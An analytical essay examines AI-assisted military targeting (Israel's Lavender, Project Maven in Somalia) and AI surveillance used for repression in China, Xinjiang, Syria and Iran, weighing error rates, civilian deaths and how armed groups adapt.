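Israel has used software called Lavender to rate almost everyone in Gaza. After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel's military began bombing Gaza on a huge scale and targeted even low-ranking militants. Much of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

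According to these officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender used a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give a program the records of known militants and of many other people whose status they don't know. The program looks for features that set the known militants apart, then rates everyone else by those features. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of suspicious features, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses.

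The method works best if the known militants are typical of the unknown ones. One officer told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, and those were the people it most wanted Lavender to find. The war also made some of the features less informative, because many civilians changed phones and addresses once the bombing began.

At its peak, Lavender flagged 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and judged that 90% had the right affiliation. The military then allowed officers to use the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the voice on the phone was a man's, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. This check could catch the mistake if a militant had given his phone to his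 wife, but not to his son or brother.

At that pace, one reviewer could check all 37,000 people in about 206 hours. If each review took a full day, 100 analysts would need about a year. Another officer defended the short checks by saying junior militants weren't worth the manpower. So the reviews were short because of how many people the military chose to bomb and how quickly.

The 90% figure refers to the people Lavender flagged, so it implies about 3,700 wrong selections out of 37,000. Suppose Gaza had 40,000 militants, a number one of Abraham's sources used as an example, among its 2.3 million people. If Lavender flagged 33,300 of them and 3,700 other people, it wrongly flagged only about 0.16% of those who weren't militants. Nine in ten of its selections would still be right because militants made up nearly 2% of the population. In the city with 100 resisters in a million, a program with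 the same error rates would flag 83 resisters and about 1,640 innocent people, so about 19 in 20 of its selections would be wrong.

Even in Gaza, the 90% figure may be too high. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample defined militants just as loosely, they would have counted a wrongly selected policeman as a correct identification.

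The threshold also varied. Officers told +972 Magazine that on days when they ran out of targets, they attacked people with lower ratings because their superiors kept demanding more targets. With the lower threshold, the software sometimes selected police officers and civil defence workers. In this account, the threshold depended partly on how many targets commanders wanted that day, whereas Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a ruler weighing one kind of error against the other.

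Most civilian deaths may have had little to do with Lavender's mistakes. Two officers said the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and it often bombed these men at home with their families. If Lavender's list was 90% right, 100 such strikes would target about ten wrong men, but the rules would permit up to 2,000 bystander deaths. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham's editor cites an internal Israeli intelligence database implying that 83% of Gaza's dead were civilians, which could be consistent with a list that accurate. Even if every target had been correctly identified, such strikes would not have been selective for the people living nearby.

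Israel's military rejects much of this account. It told the Guardian that the system was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed militants eligible for attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and said analysts must independently verify each target. It also said it assessed the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike, and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

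The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of AI at Unit 8200 gave in 2023. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in 2021, and said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. The claim about verification is harder to judge, because the rules may have required checks that officers skipped. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the systems, but concludes that the evidence suggests more concern for speed than accuracy.

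### Project Maven in Somalia

The United States has used AI in a longer and much smaller air campaign in Somalia, mainly against the armed group al-Shabaab. Project Maven's software arrived at an airbase there in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that with the two years after, using Airwars' records of strikes that people attributed to US forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results:

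| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes account for the other 19. With so few strikes, the rise from 1 in 7 strikes to 1 in 5 could easily be chance. These figures don't support the idea that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, and they are only weak evidence that it made each strike more dangerous.

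They also can't show that Maven caused the additional strikes. In 2017, before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty International blamed the broader mandate for deaths such as those of three men on 12 November 2017, about a month before Maven reached Somalia. President Obama had already widened the authority to strike in 2016, according to The War Horse, so the rules also changed during the earlier period.

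The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, based on reports that it rates as fair or that US forces have confirmed. US forces have confirmed only five of these deaths. The two minimum counts in Shabibi's comparison total 104 in four years, so they presumably include some weaker reports. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* adds that observers may attribute other countries' strikes to the United States.

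A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, but the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it. In response to the investigation, Palantir called its technology critical to protecting civilians in war. That could be true of the current software even if the first version did nothing to protect Somalis. Early models sometimes detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that Bot Mutiny cites.

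Better detection of objects would not necessarily prevent mistakes about people. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle near the compound that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. He lost an arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If his account is true, the software correctly detected the vehicle, but people wrongly concluded that the men inside were a threat.

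Even the US military may be unable to trace the software's part in such errors. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The strike was one of a series on more than 85 targets, and a senior official said at the time that Maven had helped to identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When Airwars asked about the software's role for *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the official had described. Without records of which strikes used the software, the Pentagon can't calculate the software's false-positive rate.

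## How armed groups adapt to drones and surveillance

A targeting program's error rates also change over time, because the people it targets learn what gets their friends killed and stop doing it. Armed groups have responded to drones mainly by killing informers, moving their operations elsewhere, splitting into smaller and quieter units, and flying their own drones. Better sensors would help much more against some of these responses than against others.

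### Killing informers

In late 2009 the leaders of the main militant groups in Pakistan's tribal areas set up a unit called the Lashkar-e-Khorasan to hunt down people who spied for the United States. Militants circulated videos of confessions and left bodies in public places, with notes that named the crime and warned others. They believed the drones were successful because of spies. Abu Yahya al-Libi, an al-Qaeda commander, wrote that year that spies were the Americans' "eyes to see the hidden things that they cannot see".

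Bauer, Reese and Ruby (2022), in *Does Insurgent Selective Punishment Deter Collaboration?*, combined a new dataset of militants' killings of alleged collaborators with data on what each drone strike achieved. They found that strikes killed half as many militant leaders and fighters after such killings. Killing an alleged collaborator could protect militants by removing one source of information or by frightening the others, and they think fear is the more likely explanation.

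Militants probably searched hardest for spies after especially deadly strikes. Strikes that follow an unusually deadly one tend to kill fewer people regardless, so the murders of suspected spies may not explain all of the fall in deaths. The fall is still what Kalyvas's theory predicts. Neighbours could learn from the note on a body why the man had died and how to avoid dying the same way, but they often couldn't learn this from a drone strike.

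An armed group can make even very good software less effective by murdering informers. In the earlier example, informers supplied 200 names, half of them right, and the program then found 99 of the city's 100 resisters. If murders silence nine in ten informers and only 20 names come in, the program will find about 10 resisters. It will still wrongly flag hardly anyone, but it will miss the other 90 resisters. The ruler could go back to scanning the whole city, but that would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

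Constant surveillance might make these murders riskier for the killers, who have to travel, seize someone and leave the body where people will find it. A system that watched every road could be used to track them home. But a few successful murders may be enough to keep a district silent. Militants might also go on killing "spies" even after automated systems could find targets without informants. Those killings would be close to random, which by Kalyvas's logic could turn villagers against the militants.

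### Moving to the cities

Gartzke and Walsh (2022) argue in *The drawbacks of drones* that drone strikes in Pakistan also pushed militants out of the mountains. Militants who move to a city don't know the area and face a stronger government, so they turn to attacking civilians. Gartzke and Walsh found that strikes that killed militants increased terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets. Civilian deaths from the strikes had no discernible effect on terrorism.

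Displaced fighters, rather than angry volunteers, may have carried out the extra suicide bombings that Saeed and Spagat found far from the strikes. If so, more accurate targeting would not help, because killing militants would drive violence into the cities even if no bystanders died.

The evidence that militants bombed cities because strikes displaced them, rather than out of anger at civilian deaths, is not conclusive. The CIA probably killed the most militants when the groups were large and active, and large, active groups also bomb more cities. Unreliable counts of civilian deaths also make it harder to detect any effect of those deaths.

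Cities are probably also a bad place to hide from an automated system, because they have more cameras and phones than the mountains, and police who can make arrests. Militants who can cross a border are better off doing so, as the Pakistani Taliban found after 2021.

Gartzke argues in *Democracy and Robots* that automation would put civilians in danger. The weaker side in a war against a rich country usually can't destroy its army, so it tries to kill enough soldiers to make the war unpopular. If machines do the fighting, it has no soldiers to kill. It must then either give in at the outset or find something else to attack, and Gartzke thinks the obvious solution is to target non-combatants.

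This is a deduction, not a finding, and it doesn't show how often the weaker side would give in. It also depends on which civilians the attackers can reach. Militants in Waziristan could rarely reach Americans, so their reprisals killed Pakistanis. People resisting a fully automated ruler at home would have much closer targets, including the technicians and officials the system still needed.

### Hiding, and what it costs

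Somalia has the longest record of drone strikes in Africa, beginning with the continent's first confirmed strike, which hit a convoy of the armed group al-Shabaab in June 2011 (Allen 2025, *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa’s Armed Conflicts*). An American drone killed the group's leader, Ahmed Abdi Godane, in 2014, and American and Turkish strikes have since helped the government retake territory. Al-Shabaab responded by spreading out its forces, regrouping in places that aircraft could not easily watch, and returning to hit-and-run attacks. The government had too few soldiers to hold the territory it had retaken.

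Hiding makes it harder for a group to coordinate. By 2011, al-Qaeda's leaders in Waziristan feared that a letter from there might take two or three months to arrive. If the reply took as long, a leader would wait four to six months for an answer he needed to make a decision, and could make only two or three such decisions a year. His units would have to make most decisions themselves, which loosens central control much as a leader's death does. Scattered fighters also find it harder to train together, collect taxes or capture a town.

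During Ethiopia's war in Tigray, Tigrayan forces advanced in the open to within 200 kilometres of the capital, Addis Ababa, with no drones and no substantial air defences. The government's drones helped to stop them and then supported a counteroffensive. By 2022 the army had surrounded Mekelle, Tigray's capital, and the war ended with a negotiated ceasefire and the disarmament of the Tigrayan forces. Allen concludes that drones are devastating against forces that operate in the open with long supply lines, but of limited use against guerrillas who blend in with the population.

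Drones can therefore keep rebels small and scattered, and many governments would accept that result. But a group can hide for years and then come back. In November 2026 the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, a research institute within the US Department of Defense, described al-Shabaab as on the "precipice" of taking Mogadishu. It blamed a power struggle between Somalia's federal and state governments. Al-Shabaab had survived fifteen years of strikes and was able to exploit that struggle.

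### Drones in the hands of armed groups

Pakistani militants now fly small drones over some of the districts where the CIA once hunted them. These districts are in the former tribal areas, which became part of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province in 2018. *Quadcopter Proliferation In Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (Mohanty, 2026) counts 60 attacks with quadcopters (four-rotor drones) between the start of 2026 and 12 July. They killed 36 people and injured 178, a sharp rise from 2025. On 2 July a drone aimed at a checkpoint in Bajaur hit a house instead and killed three civilians, two of them children.

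The security forces use quadcopters too, and their strikes have also killed civilians. The provincial police say they stopped 341 drone attacks in early 2026, which would be more than five for every one that got through, though they have an obvious reason to overstate the number. Quadcopters remain a small part of the violence. Sixty attacks in just over six months is about nine a month, while Pakistan as a whole had 225 armed attacks in September alone.

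Some armed groups in Africa now carry out drone attacks themselves. In September 2023, fighters from JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel (the dry belt south of the Sahara), dropped two bombs from a drone on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither exploded. By mid-November 2026, JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks, according to figures in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). The total is 235 when it includes attacks by the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led separatist group in northern Mali, and its predecessors.

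The groups bought commercial drones, captured others from armies, and learned from outsiders. An FLA spokesman told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians, who wanted to hurt the Russian forces supporting Mali's government, had trained its members on a 30-day course in 2023. The group first attacked with drones about ten months later. allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026) cites a September 2026 CNN report that around fifteen Ukrainian specialists were working with the FLA. One of them said he coordinated rebel operations remotely. The FLA denies that Ukrainians took a direct part in its operations, and Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups.

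Drone expertise then moved between groups. JNIM's drone activity increased after an officer linked to the FLA's drone operations joined it in 2024, according to *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025). The Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its affiliate around Lake Chad. *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine's Drone War* (Peterson, 2026) reports that tactics similar to those used in Ukraine have also appeared in Myanmar, Colombia and Mexico.

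Whether an armed group adopts drones seems to depend more on access to expertise than on having suffered from drones itself. An analyst at the International Crisis Group told Dass that armed groups may have adopted drones because governments were using them so effectively. Al-Shabaab fits this explanation poorly, because it has faced American drones since 2011 but by October 2025 still had not attacked anyone with an armed drone. Groups that had faced drones for much less time, but had found good teachers, were years ahead of it.

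In April 2026 the FLA and JNIM launched simultaneous attacks across Mali. They seized several towns and killed the defence minister at his home near the capital. In the northern town of Kidal, rebel drones struck the ground station from which the army controlled its Turkish drones. These rebels had come into the open, as the Tigrayans had, but unlike the Tigrayans they had drones.

Africa Center publications show how quickly the advantage shifted toward armed groups. In April 2025, Allen wrote that armed groups were increasingly challenging governments' usual technological advantage. Eighteen months later, in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, Allen (2026) judged that accessible drones had given non-state actors the advantage and that governments would need layered defences.

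### Many strikes and few victories

African governments have greatly increased their own drone strikes. At least 31 countries have acquired military drones, most often from Turkey. Recorded strikes across the continent, including those by foreign powers and armed groups, rose from 31 in 2020 to 484 in 2024, and deaths from them rose from 69 to 1,176. Sudan and the Sahel accounted for 84% of the strikes in 2024, and the wars there continued. Deaths linked to militant Islamist violence in Africa have exceeded 20,000 a year for four years in a row.

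Reliance on drones often goes together with greater instability, according to analysts writing for West Point's Modern War Institute. Governments buy drones when they are losing, so this correlation doesn't show that drones cause instability. It is better evidence against the hope that drones would end these wars.

Brendon Cannon, who studied the subject with Ash Rossiter, similarly concludes in allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* that drones bring tactical gains but rarely victory. Many of the reasons are mundane. The Bayraktar TB2, the most popular combat drone in Africa, has a range of about 300 kilometres, so Ethiopia had to move its TB2s to another base to reach Tigray. Dust and cloud hide targets. Crews crash aircraft or aim at the wrong place. In 2023, a Nigerian strike killed about 85 civilians because of an incorrect grid reference.

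Automation could remove some of these problems. Software should make fewer mistakes with grid references, and a force with enough cheap drones could afford to base them everywhere. But automation can't do much about dust, and the force would still need fuel, spare parts and secure bases in districts the government doesn't control. Cannon also points out that drones are poor at holding territory, which would still be true without pilots.

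Mali is the most recent example of a government and its allies trying to solve the problem with more strikes. After the April offensive, air and drone strikes rose from just under seven a week to nearly 16, and recorded deaths rose from just under 25 a week to more than 60, according to *Russia’s Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* (Lewis, 2026). Each strike killed between three and four people on average both before and after April, so the extra deaths came from the greater number of strikes. Malian and Russian forces retook some of the lost territory, but the rebels still hold large areas.

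Conflict Insights Group, the research organisation that produced the figures, expects civilian deaths to help the rebels recruit, but studies of Pakistan disagree about whether such deaths have that effect. The deaths themselves are better documented. Vandermeersch (2026), in *A Recurring Pattern*, reports evidence that contradicts the Malian government's claim that its drone strikes are precise and hit only terrorists.

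The drones also failed to give governments the warning they had hoped for. Reconnaissance did not detect the rebel forces that defeated Malian and Russian troops at Tinzaouaten in July 2024, or the attack on Bamako, the capital, later that year. The Modern War Institute's analysts argue that confidence in drones diverts money from other intelligence work, and that inaccurate strikes make residents less willing to cooperate. Governments that rely on drones because they have few informers may therefore lose some of the informers they have.

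The evidence from Africa comes from cheap drones flown by people, mostly for weak states. We can learn much less from it about what a rich state could do with thousands of autonomous aircraft and the factories to replace those it loses.

### Whether systems that learn quickly would win the race

Software might shorten the time a government needs to respond to each new tactic. Once a central program has learned to recognise a tactic, its owner can update every drone in the fleet overnight, while an army has to retrain its soldiers. But the benefit depends on how fast the other side changes. Suppose rebels have the upper hand from the moment they find a new tactic until the government learns to counter it:

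| Government's time to respond (invented) | Rebels' time to find a new tactic | Share of the time rebels are ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 80% |
| 1 month | 3 months | 25% |
| 1 month | 1 week | About 80% |

In the second row, automation helps the government a great deal. In the third, the rebels have also sped up, perhaps with AI models anyone can download, and the government is no better off than before it automated.

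*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) analysed 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in the Sahel between September 2023 and July 2026. It found that groups now copy each other's new capabilities in as little as two months. Groups prepare for months or years before they show a new capability in public, so defenders who plan against past attacks are preparing for a threat that is about 18 months out of date. In a simulation, an integrated defence stopped about 90% of standard drones but only 51% of a newer type that the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) already had.

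The defenders' main problem, however, was a lack of equipment rather than slow learning. They used a counter-drone system in only ten of the 245 incidents, because most sites had no such system or only a basic one. A program that learns overnight can't help a base that has no equipment to run it on. Lyammouri and Milnes also think the groups are limited more by their supply of drones than by their skill. A state with money and factories should therefore do much better than Mali has, whichever side learns faster.

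Software also improves much faster when its results are known quickly, so automation should shorten the cycle most in contests such as shooting down drones. When a defence system fires at an approaching drone, the result is clear within seconds, and thousands of such encounters would provide plenty of data for improving the system. It may take months for anyone to discover whether a program correctly labelled a man as a courier, and they may never find out if a missile kills him first.

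Suppose a group changes how its couriers behave, and a program needs 50 confirmed examples to recognise the new pattern. If investigators confirm five a month, collecting the examples will take ten months. Cutting the time to retrain the program from a month to an hour would reduce the total delay only from eleven months to ten. Nobody catches the couriers who adapt best, so they provide no examples. More capable AI might need far fewer examples, or predict the new habits before they appeared, but someone would still have to check its predictions before trusting it to kill people.

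Several of the most effective adaptations don't involve fooling a sensor. A fighter who stops using his phone gives the people listening nothing to hear, but he also becomes more isolated, and better surveillance can isolate him further. A group that crosses a border is out of reach for political reasons, unless the state is willing to strike inside its neighbour's territory. Killing informers frightens people whom the government needs, and this may work even if cameras record every murder.

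Attacks on civilians in cities may be the hardest adaptation to counter. Attackers can choose among thousands of undefended places, and they need only a few people who have not yet drawn attention. Learning from past bombings helps to catch people who resemble past bombers. Finding attackers who don't resemble them, and who have done nothing yet, requires scanning a whole city, which produces many false alarms.

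## Whether surveillance can prevent unrest without strikes

Police can release someone they arrested by mistake, so a government with police in every district can act on weaker evidence than one that fights from the air. It may hardly need to kill anyone. China has taken this approach further than any other country. In an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei calls it "preventive repression", because the police act before a protest instead of cracking down afterwards.

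### Arresting the people who would start a protest

Many people would join a protest but never start one. The police look for the few who might start one, detain or threaten them before they attract a following, and let everyone else believe they would be next. Like drone strikes on militant leaders, this approach is based on the assumption that a few people are hard to replace, but arrests don't kill bystanders.

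Rulers who can't tell committed opponents from people with milder complaints often keep both groups quiet with benefits for everyone, such as pensions and clinics. These satisfy the milder critics and leave the committed ones without followers. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that surveillance lets rulers save money by arresting the committed opponents and spending less on everybody else.

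Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police system that China built in phases. The first phase linked population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them. About 40 prefectures (the level of government below the province) finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Security spending then rose 11.6% more in the counties of the early prefectures than elsewhere. A second method, which accounts for each county's spending the year before, gives a difference of 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits. Spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly in the early prefectures.

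The second phase put street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Afterward, each pilot county detained an average of 0.095 more known political prisoners a year than other counties. That is a large increase relative to the average of 0.13 for all counties, but it amounts to about 63 extra prisoners a year (660 × 0.095) among roughly 330 million people. The true number must be higher, since human rights groups don't hear of every case. Even so, if this was enough to keep the pilot counties quiet, preventive repression requires very few arrests.

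However, Xu measured arrests and spending, not unrest. By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more people than the others. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents may have learned to hide from the cameras. The data fit both explanations, but only the first would benefit the ruler.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, measured unrest directly. They collected 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news, along with police contracts for facial-recognition software. Police bought more of this software after unrest, so simply comparing places that had it with places that didn't would make it look useless or harmful. Beraja and colleagues used the weather instead. Some weather makes it more likely that a crowd will gather, especially when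 people elsewhere in China are already protesting. If facial recognition works, the same weather should cause less unrest where the police have more of it. In simplified form, they estimated:

Unrest = a × police AI + b × weather + c × (weather × police AI) + baselines for each prefecture and quarter

Here "weather" means the amount of unrest expected from the weather, and "police AI" means the facial-recognition contracts the local police had signed by the previous quarter. All variables are in standard deviations. The estimates were b = 0.92 and c = −0.23. With an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation friendlier to protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more police AI, the same weather raised unrest by only 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, about a quarter less. When facial recognition and high-resolution cameras were analyzed together, the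 effect of the weather fell by more than half, from 0.91 to 0.34, while cameras alone made no difference.

Unlike the weather, the purchases weren't random, and a police force that buys facial recognition may also recruit more informers or put more pressure on employers. Beraja and colleagues ruled out some explanations of this kind. For example, facial recognition bought by hospitals, banks and schools had no such effect, so the result doesn't simply reflect efficient local government. But the basic estimate is only just distinguishable from chance, and only about a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as a threatened boycott.

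Beraja and colleagues also found that, in average weather, places with more facial recognition and more cameras had 0.25 standard deviations more unrest. The most likely reason is that the places with the most unrest bought the most equipment. By these estimates, the technology reduced unrest only when the weather was at least 0.43 standard deviations more favorable to protest than usual (0.2462 ÷ 0.5688). The study is therefore better evidence that facial recognition dampens sudden surges of unrest than that it makes a city calmer in general. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's stability mainly to AI.

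*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, reaches a similar conclusion from different data. It compares the locations of 136,330 protests with those of surveillance cameras that software found in 8.2 million street photographs. The most heavily watched places had fewer protests within 200 metres of the cameras and perhaps slightly more between 200 and 400 metres away, which would fit protesters moving a short distance to avoid them. The number of cameras had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. This is only a correlation, but both studies suggest that cameras matter mostly because they help the police identify people, and that the sight of a camera deters few people from protesting.

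Fear of being watched also seems to fade. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that surveillance makes Chinese citizens follow everyday rules more closely at first, but less so once they get used to it and learn what they can get away with. Governments may still prefer digital surveillance to human spies. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu 2023) reports an experiment with Chinese students in which digital surveillance damaged people's trust in one another less than in-person surveillance did.

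Surveillance still needs people, though. Pei thinks the Chinese state owes its control less to facial recognition and location tracking than to the many people who watch and inform for it. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. So software seems to replace some patrols, but this was in a country that already had an official or an informer on most streets.

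### Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is the strongest evidence that surveillance can prevent unrest without strikes. It had about 24 million people in 2017, nearly half of them Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. Riots in its capital, Ürümqi, killed about 200 people in 2009, and attackers killed 39 at a market there in May 2014. China's government says there has been no terrorist attack in Xinjiang since the end of 2016. Outsiders can't investigate freely, but no credible report of a major attack has emerged. Open protest by Uyghurs has almost disappeared too. After almost ten years, this comes close to a lasting end to organised resistance.

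The campaign began in earnest when Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016. Its software, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official records, and sends officers the names of people to investigate. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used with the platform. The app prompted them to investigate people who used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or left home by the back door. A leaked bulletin shows that in one week of June 2017, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps for "education and training" and jailed 706.

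Researchers and UN experts have estimated that the camps, which China calls vocational training centres, held about a million people, most of them Uyghurs. That is about 8% of Xinjiang's Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. If the detentions were spread evenly, about a third of households of five would have lost at least one member (1 − 0.92^5). The authorities therefore relied on mass detention rather than detaining a few organisers to frighten the rest. In the calibration dilemma, this amounts to setting a very low threshold for detention and accepting a huge number of false positives.

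They also needed an enormous number of people. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that Xinjiang advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs in Chen's first year and planned about 7,500 small police stations, often a few hundred metres apart in the cities. More than a million officials took turns staying with Uyghur and other minority families, where they could see who prayed or owned a Quran. That is over 40 officials for every 1,000 residents, twice the planners' rule of 20, although each stayed only a few days at a time. Security spending nearly doubled in 2017, to about 58 billion yuan, or about 2,400 yuan per resident.

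The software, the police and the camps all arrived within about a year, so nobody can separate their effects by looking at Xinjiang alone. Other cases suggest that the police and the camps mattered more. Tibet had large riots in 2008. Chen, who governed Tibet before Xinjiang, used closely spaced police posts and visiting officials there from 2011, and its cities stayed quiet without anything like the IJOP. Britain in South Africa and Italy in Libya ended revolts with camps and without computers. The rest of China has plenty of facial recognition but no mass internment, and researchers have mapped well over 100,000 protests there.

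Software probably made the campaign faster and more thorough. Without it, the authorities could have interned people village by village, as colonial armies did, but they would have struggled to keep track of the millions who remained outside the camps. Automated surveillance may now be doing work that patrols once did. China said in late 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated", and visitors have reported fewer checkpoints since, yet the region has stayed quiet. But imprisonment and fear could also help explain the quiet. Official figures show more than half a million criminal prosecutions in Xinjiang between 2017 and 2021. Many of those convicted are serving long sentences, and people who remember the camps might keep quiet even if the cameras stopped working.

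*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares the IJOP with five other systems, including Israel's Lavender. It concludes that such systems enable repression because of choices by developers, administrators and users, such as giving police access to records that other agencies collected. In Xinjiang, the decision to intern people for trivial reasons mattered more than how accurately the platform detected those reasons.

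Few rulers could copy the campaign. Uyghurs make up less than 1% of China's population, so the state could pay for it with money from the rest of the country and staff much of it with people who had no ties to Uyghurs. A government facing resistance from most of its own citizens would have neither advantage.

### Health codes and blank paper

During the Covid-19 pandemic, China used a phone app to give nearly everyone a green, yellow or red code. A red code could keep its holder out of trains and shops or confine him to his home. In June 2022, officials in Henan province turned the codes red for 1,317 people who were trying to recover their savings from several failed rural banks. The officials did this to stop them from gathering in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital.

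The red codes delayed the depositors' protest by only a few weeks. Surveillance should have been ideal for this case, because the banks' records already showed who had a grievance. But the use of the codes caused a national scandal, and the government punished five officials. On 10 July about 1,000 depositors protested in Zhengzhou. Men in plain clothes beat them, and within days the authorities announced that they would start to repay the smaller accounts.

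A larger failure followed that autumn. On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had kept them from escaping. Crowds marched in the city the next night, and over the weekend protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and many universities. People held up blank sheets of paper, so the police had no forbidden slogan to cite. No organisation was behind the protests, so the police had no leaders to arrest beforehand. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that a surveillance apparatus "tuned to identify individuals" struggled with a mass response to a shared frustration. On 7 December the government dropped most of its pandemic restrictions. The virus was already escaping control and the economy was suffering, so the protests may only have hastened the decision.

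These protests began in Ürümqi, one of the most closely watched cities in the world. By most accounts, the marchers there were largely Han Chinese, while Uyghurs stayed home, although the fire's victims were Uyghurs. Both groups lived under the same cameras, but a Uyghur who marched could expect much worse punishment. This is only one night in one city, but it suggests that people there feared being sent to the camps more than being watched.

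Surveillance worked better after the protests than before them. Police in Beijing used location data to identify people whose phones had been nearby, then called or visited them, and detained some participants. No protests on that scale have followed. But the government had also given the protesters what most of them wanted, so it is hard to tell how much of the calm came from fear.

### Turning off the internet in Syria and Iran

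A government can watch people through their phones only if it lets them use their phones. The political scientist Anita Gohdes studied Syria, where the government cut off the internet in some places and left it on in others during the civil war that began in 2011. In early results, Gohdes (2014) found that about one in four government killings targeted a particular person where the internet was fully accessible, compared with fewer than one in ten where there was none. Her book *Repression in the Digital Age* (2023) covers the war up to 2015, and she summarises it in a CPH Tech Policy Brief. Digital surveillance mattered less where the government had soldiers and officials present, presumably because they could supply the names of people to target.

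Online surveillance may have helped the Syrian government choose its victims, but the difference in targeting could have another cause. The government often cut the internet just as it launched an offensive, and the heavy shelling would have killed indiscriminately even if the internet had stayed on. Even with full internet access, three in four killings were untargeted. At best, surveillance made the violence somewhat more selective, and it did not prevent years of war.

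Iran's government also gave up online surveillance in November 2019, when it cut off the internet for about a week during mass protests. Gohdes argues that the shutdown was meant to hide the killing of protesters and to frighten witnesses into silence. The next wave of protests began in 2022, when a young woman died in the custody of the morality police. After those protests, the authorities installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the headscarf law, but many women kept breaking it.

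Iran's cameras did not prevent the country's largest protests since the 1979 revolution, in January 2026. Millions demonstrated across all 31 provinces, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. The government cut off the internet again, and its forces fired into the crowds from streets and rooftops. Iran Human Rights, an organisation based in Norway, found that 91% of the deaths it could date occurred on 8 and 9 January.

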